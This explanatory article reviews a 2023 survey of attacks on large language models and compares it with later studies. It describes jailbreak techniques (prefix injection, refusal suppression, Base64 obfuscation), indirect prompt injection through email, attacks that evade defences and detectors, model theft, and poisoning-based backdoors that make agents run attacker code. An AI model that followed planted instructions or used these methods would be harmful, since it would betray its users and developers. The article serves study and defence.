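# Esmradi, Yip and Chan's 2023 Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models

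## What is the survey, and how does it classify attacks?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text. As companies built these models into chatbots, email assistants and search engines, researchers and hobbyists published ways to attack them. Some attacks get a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse, while others copy the model or corrupt its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Attack Techniques, Implementation, and Mitigation Strategies* (2023), by Esmradi, Yip and Chan, is an early attempt to organize this literature and covers over 100 research works.

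The Third International Conference on Ubiquitous Security, held in Exeter on 1–3 November 2023, accepted the survey, and the authors posted it online on 18 December. Springer's proceedings, *Ubiquitous Security* (2024), contain 29 full papers from 91 submissions. The survey appears under "Cyberspace Security", alongside papers on Android malware and post-quantum cryptography. *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Assessing Resilience Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yip, Esmradi and Chan, 2024), a short paper that followed a month later, lists their affiliation as the Logistics and Supply Chain MultiTech R&D Centre in Hong Kong.

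In the survey's abstract, Esmradi and colleagues set out to analyse each type of attack, identify the newest methods, assess how well known mitigations work and where they fall short, and summarise future defences. They start from the observation that vulnerabilities persisted even in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They also include attacks they carried out themselves alongside attacks reported by others. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), compares the survey with other work. It credits the survey with at least partial coverage of both attacks and defences, but lists no models or attacks for it under empirical evaluation. The attacks that Esmradi and colleagues carried out are therefore probably best read as illustrations, not as measurements.

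### What the model receives

What an LLM takes in helps explain why these attacks are possible. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, write the model as a function f that takes the tokens t₁ to tₙ and returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming at position n+1. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again for position n+2, repeating this step hundreds of times for a long answer.

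An LLM application, a product built around a model, fills that sequence from several sources. The developer writes a system message with the standing instructions, the user types a request, and the application may add material fetched from elsewhere. Li and Fung's *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* gives the example of an email assistant whose system message is a line or two about summarising emails. When the user asks for a summary of today's unread mail, the application retrieves the emails and puts their text in the same input as the system message, so a stranger who sent one of the emails has written part of that input.

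Developers put special markers between these parts and train models to give the system message more weight than the rest. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learned the extra weight from examples. It has no separate mechanism for treating some tokens as commands and others as data. Li and Fung compare the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address.

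After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore give it safety training so that it refuses harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Refusals come from the same parameters as the rest of the model's output, so they are also a matter of probability, and an attacker can search for a wording that makes refusal unlikely. An input that succeeds in this is called a jailbreak.

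### Attacks on applications and attacks on models

Esmradi and colleagues divide attacks into those on the models themselves and those on the applications that use them. They separate the two because, according to the abstract, attacking a model takes expertise, access to model data and a good deal of time, whereas more people can attack an application. Attacks on applications were also drawing more attention by 2023.

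The abstract names the two categories but doesn't list which attacks belong in each. The table below applies the abstract's criterion to six common types of attack. It also shows when each one happens, which matters for the comparison with other surveys.

| Target | Type of attack | What the attacker does | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Direct prompt injection | Types input that makes the model break its instructions or safety rules | In use |
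| Application | Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that the application reads | In use |
| Model | Model theft | Copies the model's parameters or behaviour, often by querying it many times | In use |
| Model | Data reconstruction | Recovers training data from the model | Mostly in use |
| Model | Data poisoning | Adds or alters training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants | In training |
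| Model | Model hijacking | Poisons the model so that it also performs a hidden task | In training |

A follow-up paper by Yip and colleagues supports this reason well for attacks on applications. They collected 115 prompt injection attacks, keeping an attack only if it worked on at least one of five models, including GPT-4. Their sources included research papers, a public list of jailbreaks on GitHub, and a wikiHow article on five easy ways around ChatGPT's filters. Someone following the wikiHow article needs neither expertise nor access to model data.

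The division by difficulty is less clean for text that anyone can type but that takes skill to produce. Li and Fung describe Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses a model's gradients (the internal signals that show how a small change in the input would change the output) to search for a string of near-nonsense that suppresses refusals when added to a request. The search needs full access to some model, but the finished string also works on commercial models whose internals the attacker has never seen. The same attack falls on both sides of the division because producing the string takes expertise but anyone can paste it.

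Some attacks on models need little access. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a form of data poisoning in which the attacker edits a crowd-sourced site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot of it goes into a training set. The attacker must time the edit well but needs no contact with the model or its developer. Model theft by querying can start from an ordinary customer account, though finishing it may take many queries and some skill. Target and difficulty go together often enough to make a workable rule of thumb, but the survey's division is more convincing as a division by target than by difficulty.

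Read that way, the classification is useful mainly for deciding who has to act. A company that rents a model and builds an email assistant on it cannot inspect the training data, but it can control which emails enter the input and what the assistant may do without asking. The company that trained the model can inspect the data but has little control over the application. Jailbreaks are harder to assign because they arrive through the application but exploit a weakness in the model's safety training. The application's builder can screen for them but cannot fix the cause. Hong and colleagues deal with this by classifying vulnerabilities, meaning the failures inside the model that attacks exploit, separately from attack methods. In their comparison, the survey by Esmradi and colleagues does not explicitly cover vulnerabilities in this sense.

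### Dividing attacks by time

Most of the later surveys considered here sort attacks by when they happen. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal separate attacks during training, such as poisoning, from attacks on a trained model, such as prompt injection. They take the idea from older work on machine learning security, which distinguished "causative" attacks, where the attacker influences the training data, from "exploratory" ones, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe the results.

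From this, a defender can tell whether a fix has to come before release or can come after it, which the division by target leaves unclear. As the last column of the table shows, attacks on applications all happen while the system is in use, but only some attacks on models do. Poisoning has to be caught in the data, before or during training, while theft and data reconstruction can be slowed after release by limiting queries or watching for odd patterns in them.

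Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's division by time also has a gap. They state that they leave out attacks on the model itself, such as model stealing, where the attacker is after the trained parameters. Theft would fit their scheme well enough as an attack after training, but they were interested in attacks that change what a model learns or outputs and in leaks of private data, and theft is neither. Esmradi and colleagues' division has an obvious place for it.

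Xu and Parhi's *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) divides attacks into three phases: training, inference (the running of a trained model) and a last phase that it calls "service deployment" in one place and "availability and integrity" in another. The last phase covers denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that others cannot use it, and attacks on watermarks, the hidden signals that identify text as machine-made. Including this phase draws defenders' attention to availability. A scheme built around injection, theft and poisoning could easily overlook the damage done by an attacker who makes a service slow or expensive without stealing anything or extracting a forbidden answer. The weakness of the phase is that "availability and integrity" describes what the defender wants to protect, not a period of time.

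Attacks on retrieval are also hard to classify by phase. PoisonedRAG plants false text in the database from which an application fetches its answers. Xu and Parhi class it under the training phase, with other kinds of poisoning, but the attack involves no training. The planted text reaches the model when a user asks a question and the application pastes the retrieved passage into the prompt. In Xu and Parhi's example, a model that should name Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple names Bill Gates. Esmradi and colleagues' criterion would make this an attack on the application, which seems right because the operator of the database is the one who can clean it.

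A finer division of the lifecycle avoids some of these misfits. It can be divided into eight stages, namely data collection, pretraining, safety training, packaging and distribution, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and maintenance of the running product. This gives separate stages to retrieval and to distribution, where someone might tamper with a model before people download it. Tool use matters more now than it did in 2023 because many applications can send messages, run code or change files, so an injected instruction can do harm even if the model writes nothing objectionable. The drawback is a long list in which one attack can easily span three or four stages. Two categories were probably enough for an overview of the literature in 2023, but eight are more useful for checking an actual system.

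### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

Li and Fung have a more basic complaint about the surveys before theirs, which they say list "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" as distinct kinds of attack, although prompt injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective. A single attack can be both, so counting attacks of each kind gives little guidance on what to defend.

The criticism is sound and applies to some of the field. Xu and Parhi place jailbreaking and prompt injection next to each other under the inference phase. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Fung treated "prompt injection and jailbreaking" as a single category and called the two closely related and often overlapping, so they seem to have refined their view since. Their revised scheme still has the same problem. It defines two categories by when attacks happen (inference or training) and a third by purpose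 (misuse by malicious actors), then adds risks that arise from autonomous agents with no attacker involved.

Their complaint names works by Yao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Das and colleagues, but not the Hong Kong survey by Esmradi and colleagues, which is not among their 78 references. The complaint also doesn't apply to the survey's main division, since "application" and "model" are both targets. It is harder to answer one level down, where jailbreaks have to be classified.

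The follow-up paper suggests how the three authors thought about this within weeks of the survey. Yip and colleagues count role-play prompts, a standard way to jailbreak a chatbot, among the techniques of prompt injection. They separately sort their 115 attacks by purpose, into manipulated content, fraud, harm and destruction, and misinformation. This is roughly the separation that Li and Fung ask for, although the list of techniques also includes "privacy leakage", which is an attacker's goal rather than a method. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (October 2023) had already separated the two more strictly, with one column for types of attack, such as prompt injection, and another for goals, such as breaking a model's alignment.

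Yip and colleagues had a practical reason to sort by purpose. They wanted to score how well an application resists attack, and to give more weight to attacks that do more damage, and damage means something different for a fraudulent email than for a piece of hate speech. For each purpose they chose a set of factors (a fraud message, for instance, gets marks for how convincing and how personal it is) and had ChatGPT rate the attacked application's answer from 0 to 5 on each. The mean of the ratings is the attack's average impact, AIM. They then tried each attack five times on the application under test, and the share of successes is its success probability, ASP. The resilience score is

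100 × (1 − Σ(AIM × ASP) / Σ AIM),

with both sums running over all the attacks. An application that blocks everything scores 100 and one that blocks nothing scores 0. Llama 2, from Meta, scored 67.3, and ChatGLM, a Chinese open model about half its size, scored 38.2. The authors conclude that newer models tend to be more resilient, which is a lot to rest on two models that also differ in size and in training.

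Separating technique from objective still doesn't identify the attacker, which a defender needs to do. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and breaks the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. The instruction hidden in Li and Fung's email is for the assistant to search the user's mail for a credit card number and send it to a stranger. A user might ordinarily ask an assistant to find a card number in their own mail, so safety training against harmful content may never take effect. Limiting what the assistant can send, and to whom, would help more than screening requests for dangerous topics, which would do little here.

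Hong and colleagues, who review 272 studies, abandon exclusive categories and give each method every label that applies to it. The labels cover the access a method requires, the point at which it intervenes and how it searches for a weakness. A string found by gradient search and then pasted into a commercial chatbot therefore doesn't have to fit a single category. However, this scheme is much harder to remember than a division into applications and models.

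## How do attacks on LLM applications work, and do the listed defences stop them?

A defence against jailbreaks can be nearly useless against instructions planted in an email, and vice versa. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot has to get past its training to refuse, while a stranger who plants an instruction only needs the model to follow a request that may look ordinary.

### Why jailbreaks work

The best-known explanation of jailbreaks appeared five months before the survey. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces them to two weaknesses in safety training. The first, "competing objectives", arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing would go against the other two aims. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because safety training covers a much smaller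 range of text than the model learned to read from, so the model can understand some kinds of input that it never learned to refuse.

Prefix injection exploits competing objectives. The attacker asks the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement, then adds the forbidden question. The requested opening is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. The model then has to continue a text that begins with agreement, and in its training data people rarely agree enthusiastically and then refuse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the opening with a plain greeting, the attack on GPT-4 stopped working, which is good evidence that the agreement mattered and not merely the extra instruction.

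Refusal suppression works similarly, using style rules that ban the words a refusal would normally contain. Reversing the rules to encourage apologies produced no harmful answers. Wei and colleagues find the same mechanism in "DAN", a widely shared role-play prompt that gives the model dense instructions for playing a character and fixes how each answer starts.

Obfuscation exploits mismatched generalization. The attacker might write the request in a cipher or another language, split up the sensitive words, or use Base64, an encoding that turns data into plain letters and digits. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, which it had probably learned from its training text, but its safety training probably didn't include such unnatural inputs. Encoding the question mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, although doing both worked best by far. The same gap exists for inputs that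 hide nothing, such as a long run of unrelated requests or a demand for an unusual output format.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from the two developers' own red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model before outsiders do. They then tried the best attacks on 317 more requests that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when asked plainly. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the requests overall. The result on the 32 is more damaging because the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training. However, the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate, so the figures measure how often refusals failed but not how much an attacker gained.

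Designing new attacks from a theory tests it better than explaining old attacks afterwards. But Wei and colleagues used only a chat interface, so they could not observe either cause inside a model. The two causes also overlap, since they note that an encoded answer helps partly because the start of an answer influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the theory as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests one consequence of the theory, that techniques a model resists separately may succeed in combination because safety training never covered the mixture.

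### From an email to a calendar entry

Most early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks by someone else and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Suppose that Maria uses an assistant that can read her email and edit her calendar. A stranger emails her about a bake sale and includes a sentence asking any assistant that reads the message to put "buy flour" in her calendar for Saturday. When Maria asks for a summary of today's mail, the assistant reads that sentence and may follow it.

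1. The application fetches the new messages and pastes their text into the model's input, after the system message and alongside Maria's request.
2. The model processes all of this as one sequence. Markers around the email make the model less likely to act on the sentence about flour, but the sentence still has the form of a request, and training taught the model to carry out requests.
3. Along with the summary, the model writes a line in the format that the application uses for calendar commands.
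4. Ordinary software in the application recognises the format and creates the entry. It cannot tell whether the command came from Maria's request or the stranger's.
5. Maria receives an accurate summary, and on Saturday a reminder that she never asked for.

Greshake and colleagues compare this to running untrusted code. If a model follows instructions wherever it finds them, anyone who can get text into its input can, in effect, program the application. They also point out that the attack takes less technical skill and money than most other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. This fits the survey's claim that attacks on applications are the more accessible kind.

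Attackers can deliver instructions by routes other than email. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, when open in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, responded to instructions on the current web page even when the text was invisible to the user. Attackers can also place instructions in a code repository that a programming assistant reads, or in text that users copy and paste into a chatbot themselves. In a two-stage version, a short instruction tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so a filter applied to the first text does not check the main part of the attack.

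Greshake and colleagues sort the possible harms by consequence, from data theft and fraud to denial of service, because they expected techniques to change faster than consequences. Perhaps the strangest harm is a worm, in which an assistant that both reads and sends email could forward the planted instruction to Maria's contacts, whose assistants could then do the same. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built on GPT-4. These qualitative demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed. Esmradi and colleagues also carried out attacks, but these add little evidence because their abstract doesn't include the systems or the results.

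Attacks of this kind still worked on commercial assistants two years later. Nassi (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, rated 73% of the threats analysed as a high or critical risk to users. Google received the findings in advance and added specific mitigations, after which the reassessed risk fell to between very low and medium. These are expert ratings, not measured success rates, but they suggest that a company can reduce the danger considerably without solving the underlying problem.

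### What each defence interrupts

The survey's abstract mentions mitigations but does not name them. Four common ones are safety training, data anonymization, filters and auxiliary safety models. Each acts at a different point between the attacker's input and the harm it causes.

Safety training affects how the model chooses its next token, making a refusal more likely. Wei and colleagues' two causes explain its limits against jailbreaks. It does almost nothing against Maria's bake-sale email, because buying flour isn't harmful. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but that is separate training with its own weaknesses.

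Data anonymization removes or replaces names, card numbers and similar details before the model sees them, either in the training data or in the text that an application passes on. This reduces what an attacker can steal through a successful injection but does not prevent the injection, so it would not have kept the flour entry out of Maria's calendar. Assistants also often need the details that anonymization removes. For example, an assistant cannot email the dentist without the dentist's address.

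An input filter checks text before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before a user or another program does. Simple filters look for particular words, which obfuscation changes. An output filter may catch the plain answer to a disguised question, but not if the attacker has also asked for the answer in code. Greshake and colleagues note that some applications in 2023 did not apply their filters to retrieved text. Even a filter that checked retrieved text would not flag a calendar entry about groceries.

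An auxiliary safety model is a second model that checks the input or the output. It can respond to meaning instead of particular words, so it should catch more than a word filter. However, Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". A small guard model may be unable to decode text that the main model can decode, while a guard as capable as the main model makes every answer much more expensive. The guard also has to process the attacker's text, so the attacker can design that text to mislead it.

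### When the attacker can try again

A defence that usually works may still fail against repeated attempts, because the attacker may need only one success and can use a script to keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, each independent of the others. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is above 99%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, resending a blocked message 100 times will fail every time. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the message will probably do better than the formula predicts. Success rates also differ between targets, so a high average can hide a few targets against which attacks rarely succeed.

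Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate the last point. According to SuperAlign, a website that reproduces figures from the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks), injections against an agent operating a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, when Anthropic's extra safeguards were off. If the attempts had been independent, 20 would have reached 98%. The most likely explanation is that some test scenarios resisted nearly every attempt while others gave way quickly. With the safeguards on, 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time. The agent's task made more difference than the safeguards did, since injections in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts, whether the safeguards were on or off.

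### Defences under a harder test

By 2025 researchers had proposed several defences specifically for prompt injection, often reporting that attacks almost never succeeded against them. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested five. Three of them, StruQ, SecAlign and Instruction Hierarchy, train the model to prioritise its proper instructions over any in the data. The other two try to detect contaminated data. Meta's PromptGuard is a classifier, and Attention Tracker monitors whether the model's attention shifts from the original instruction to an injected one.

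The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues instead paired many ordinary tasks. For example, the model might have to correct the grammar of a sentence that contained an injected instruction to decide whether another message was spam. They scored each output from 0 to 1 by how well it completed the injected task and called the average the attack success value. One benchmark combined 700 prompts from seven language tasks into 4,900 pairs, and the other made 1,000 pairs from 200 multiple-choice exam questions.

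They used two main kinds of attack. The first is handwritten and combines several known tricks, such as falsely stating that the original task is finished. The second uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the gradient search described earlier, to find text that makes the model produce the attacker's answer. They also made adaptive versions, designed with knowledge of the defence. StruQ and SecAlign separate instructions from data with special tokens and delete those tokens from incoming data, so the adaptive attack instead uses the tokens whose internal representations are closest to those of the deleted ones.

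The table gives the attack success values for versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each cell, the first figure is for the language tasks and the second for the exam questions.

| Defence | Handwritten attack | Gradient search | Adaptive gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

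The original reports gave much lower figures under gradient search, 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign. The first column shows that both defences greatly reduced the handwritten attack, which is the one that someone without access to the model's internals could try. Adapting it barely helped, and against SecAlign the adaptive version did slightly worse. The gradient results come from small samples, 50 pairs for the language tasks and 25 for the exam questions, because the search is slow to run. StruQ and SecAlign look useful against casual attackers but weak against a skilled one who has a copy of the model.

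The defences also made the model less accurate, which the original tests did not show. Without any attack, the undefended model scored 0.45 on the exam questions, while the StruQ and SecAlign versions scored 0.35 and 0.34. Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so the defences removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The original tests compared the defended and undefended models with an older model, which they beat about equally often. Jia and colleagues point out that two models can do equally well in such a comparison and both be poor.

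OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini was already trained with Instruction Hierarchy. Against this model, the handwritten attack scored 0.68 on the language tasks and 0.75 on the exam questions. The model's ordinary scores on the same benchmarks were 0.71 and 0.73, so it apparently performed the injected tasks about as well as its intended tasks. Jia and colleagues give no results for GPT-4o mini without this training, so it is unclear whether the training helped a little or not at all.

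The detector PromptGuard caught every attack in the main test but also flagged 89% of the clean samples from the language tasks, which would make it unusable in an email assistant that handled similar text. Another detector, Attention Tracker, raised no false alarms but missed 69% of the attacks on the exam questions because its cut-off for flagging samples was poorly set. It still got a perfect score on a common measure of detectors, the area under the curve, which checks only whether contaminated samples rank above clean ones. When Jia and colleagues designed attacks to evade Attention Tracker, it missed between 66% and 96% of them on the language tasks and all of them on the exam questions.

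The injected tasks were harmless, so the scores may overstate the danger of the worst attacks, though they are about right for the example of Maria's calendar. A model that will classify a stray message as spam might still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger.

### Results from 2026

Developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their models, and the rates have fallen. The technology news site VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card of 28 May 2026, reports that injections hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts with safeguards off and extended reasoning on, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, and with safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the safeguards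 around the model. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

OpenAI reported in a 3 August update to the GPT-5.6 system card, covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, that the version called Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. OpenAI generated these with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two versions, Terra and Luna. The two sets of attacks are different, so the ratio between their success rates means little, but the bake-sale example would also lead one to expect indirect attacks to succeed more often. Training can teach a model to recognise a user's attempt to override the developer's rules, whereas a planted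 request can resemble ordinary work.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 96% in Wei and colleagues' paper. OpenAI's direct test measures attempts to override higher-priority instructions, which need not involve harmful content, and TechRepublic notes that the percentages do not give the probability of a breach in real use. The two companies' figures can't be ranked against each other either, because each company designed its own tests. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% success rate per attempt would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies here.

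Security practitioners still regard prompt injection as the leading problem. OWASP (2026), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a new top ten for LLM applications in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* adds that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent it, so that few clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare outside laboratories, and the incident data are not enough to tell which explanation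 is right.

OWASP recommends designing the system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do when that happens, Infosecurity Magazine reports. OWASP's September announcement of the list quotes Steve Wilson, who founded the top ten for LLMs, making the same point. For Maria's assistant, this could mean read-only access to the calendar while it summarises mail, or a confirmation button before it adds anything, though people who see such a button twenty times a day tend to stop reading it.

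## How do attacks on the model itself work, and do the listed defences stop them?

Limiting what Maria's assistant may do protects her calendar, but it doesn't stop a rival company from copying the model behind the assistant, or a stranger from corrupting the next version's training data. Well-known defences include proof of work against theft, deduplication and differential privacy against the recovery of training data, and "friendly noise" against poisoning. The researchers who proposed using proof of work and friendly noise this way tested them on image classifiers, not LLMs.

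### Model theft

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of stealing a model through its public interface. The attacker writes prompts that cover the abilities they want, records the target's answers, and trains their own model to answer in the same way. If M is the target and x₁ to x_N are the prompts, the attacker looks for the model M′ that minimizes Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), where L measures how much two answers differ. The owner loses confidentiality but may not notice, because the original model keeps working as before.

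*Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) traces this kind of attack to Tramèr and colleagues, who copied simple models such as decision trees in 2016. They could then reconstruct private inputs from the copies, so theft can also lead to a loss of privacy. In 2020 Krishna and colleagues copied versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, by querying them with random words instead of sensible text. Zhao and colleagues also list an attack by Carlini and colleagues on commercial models with billions of parameters, which needed no inside access. They consider it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model that large, though attackers can recover some components. A thief usually ends up with a model that behaves like the original, which may be all that a competitor wants. Some AI developers face partly contested allegations that they built their models this way.

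Proof of work requires the sender to do some computation for each query. Dwork and Naor proposed the idea in 1993 as a deterrent to junk mail, and *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to model theft. The server answers a query only after the user has solved a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. The server supplies a text, and the user must find a string to add to it so that the hash of the result starts with k zero bits. Trial and error takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can check a solution with a single calculation.

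Dziedzic and colleagues set the difficulty of the puzzles by how much a user's queries reveal, because equally hard puzzles would burden heavy customers as much as thieves. They train 50 or 250 "teacher" models on the owner's data and let them vote on each answer. When the teachers agree, the answer reveals little about the data and adds little to the user's running total. Unusual pictures split the vote and add more. The puzzles get harder as the total moves away from that of an ordinary customer.

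The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The target model was 95.6% accurate.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker with pictures of the right kind | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
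| Attacker with pictures of other things | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with computer-generated pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The most successful attacker has to do almost no extra work, because their queries look like a customer's. Dziedzic and colleagues answer that suitable pictures may be hard to collect. That is reasonable for medical scans, but someone attacking a chatbot needs only ordinary questions, which anyone can write. It is also unclear how the teacher models would vote on a paragraph of text instead of one of ten categories. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the work required for each query separately, but left this for future research. *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024) described defences against "model leeching", the copying of an LLM's skill at one task into a smaller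 model, as still an open problem.

### Data reconstruction

LLMs memorize some of their training text. To extract this text, an attacker prompts the model in ways likely to reproduce it, then works out which outputs are memorized and which are invented. This compromises the privacy of people whose details appear in the data, who may never have used the model.

Zhao and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues extracted exact training examples from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and that larger models leaked more. Email addresses and phone numbers are especially exposed because their format is distinctive. An attack called Text Revealer works even on models that only classify text. According to *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025), it was the first to reconstruct text from classifiers built on transformers, the type of network that LLMs use.

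Deduplication removes repeated passages before training. A model trained on hundreds of copies of a passage has more chances to memorize it, so removing the copies should reduce memorization, and doing so requires few resources. But one copy stays in the data, and Zhao and colleagues note that models disproportionately memorize text that is unique or rare. Deduplication would therefore help with a licence agreement copied across thousands of websites, but not with a phone number that Maria posted once.

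Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for data analysis in general, offers a mathematical guarantee for such cases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, such as the page with Maria's number, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

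S could be the set of all models that would reveal Maria's number when prompted. The inequality limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model because her page was in the data. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding it. To enforce the limit, developers typically cap each example's influence on the parameters and add random noise to every update.

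With δ = 0, the probability can grow by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7, if ε = 1, and at most e⁸, or about 2,981, if ε = 8. Suppose a model trained without Maria's page would produce her number with a probability of one in a million. Training on the page could raise this to at most about 2.7 in a million if ε = 1, but to as much as about 0.3% if ε = 8. These are upper limits, and the real increase may be far smaller, but a developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε guarantees very little.

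The guarantee covers one record. If Maria's number appears in k records, the factor becomes e^(kε), so ten copies at ε = 1 would allow an increase by a factor of about 22,000. Deduplication therefore makes differential privacy more useful, so developers have good reason to use both.

### Data poisoning

A poisoner needs to get text into the training data, which compromises the model's integrity, so it no longer behaves as the developer intended. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal use the term split-view poisoning for an attack that changes a web page after the makers of a dataset have indexed it, so that developers who download the page later get different content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, at about $60.

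Many poisoners want a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in its input. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make the largest models too hard for most attackers to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

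The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data, whereas 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 so that it would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

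Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

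Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One kind of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, and the other was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

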